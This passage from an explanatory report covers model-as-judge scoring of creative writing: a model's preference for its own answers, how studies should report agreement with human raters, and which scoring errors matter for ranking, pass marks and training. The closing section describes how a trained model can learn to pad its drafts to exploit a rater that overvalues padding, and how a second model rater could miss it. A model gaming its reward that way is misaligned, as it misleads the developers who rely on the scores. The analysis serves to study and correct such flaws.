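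Yang and colleagues tried forced choices on four models with a strong preference for their own answers and reduced that bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 20%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias. GPT-4o was not among the twenty models in the study. The study also included no human answers, so it can't show whether forced choices reduce a preference for model writing in general.

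### What should a study report?

A correlation alone doesn't reveal any of the errors that these remedies address. *LLM Review* (2026), which used a model to score stories, reports three measures for each quality: absolute agreement, correlation, and the average difference between the model's scores and people's, with its limits of agreement. About 95% of the differences should fall within those limits. If a model scores stories 0.8 points higher than people do on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the limits are 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.6, or about −0.4 to 2.0. A reader can then see both how generous the model is and how unreliable a single score is.

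For creative work, a few more facts would let others judge and correct the scores:

- the dated version of the model, the full prompt, the scale and the temperature;
- whether each score is a single run, an average of runs or an average over probabilities;
- the average and standard deviation of people's and the model's scores, separately for human and model works;
- who the human raters were and how closely they agreed;
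- the number of anchors, and the error on works that played no part in the calibration.

The separate averages matter most for measuring generosity, because anyone can use them to estimate how far a model's scores are shifted overall and how much extra credit it gives to model writing, as with the table of Llama's scores. Several of the studies that report a bias towards models don't publish these averages.

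### Which errors matter for which use?

| Use | Shift in level | Compression | Preference for model writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking works | Harmless unless scores hit the top of the scale | Tolerable if scores are not rounded and vary little between runs | Harmful if people and models both wrote the works |
| Applying a pass mark | Must be corrected | Must be corrected unless the pass mark is where the model's and people's scores cross | Passes too many model-written works |
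| Training another model | Harmless unless scores hit the top of the scale | Weakens the training signal | Can teach the model to produce whatever the rater overvalues |

The last row follows from the previous section's formula for reinforcement learning, in which a reply's probability grows in proportion to e^(β × reward). Adding two points to every story's reward multiplies each of these exponential terms by the same number, so the stories' relative probabilities stay the same. Halving the differences between rewards has the same effect as halving β, and developers can offset this by raising β, as long as the differences still exceed the noise.

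A flat bonus for model writing would cancel out too, since the model in training writes all the drafts. But the bonus probably comes from features such as padding or stock phrasing, which vary from draft to draft. Suppose two drafts are equally good and the rater gives the padded one 0.7 points more. With β at 2, training raises the odds of the padded draft from even to about 4 to 1. Human readers could catch the change by comparing stories from before and after training. A second model rater might miss it, because it could also overrate padding.
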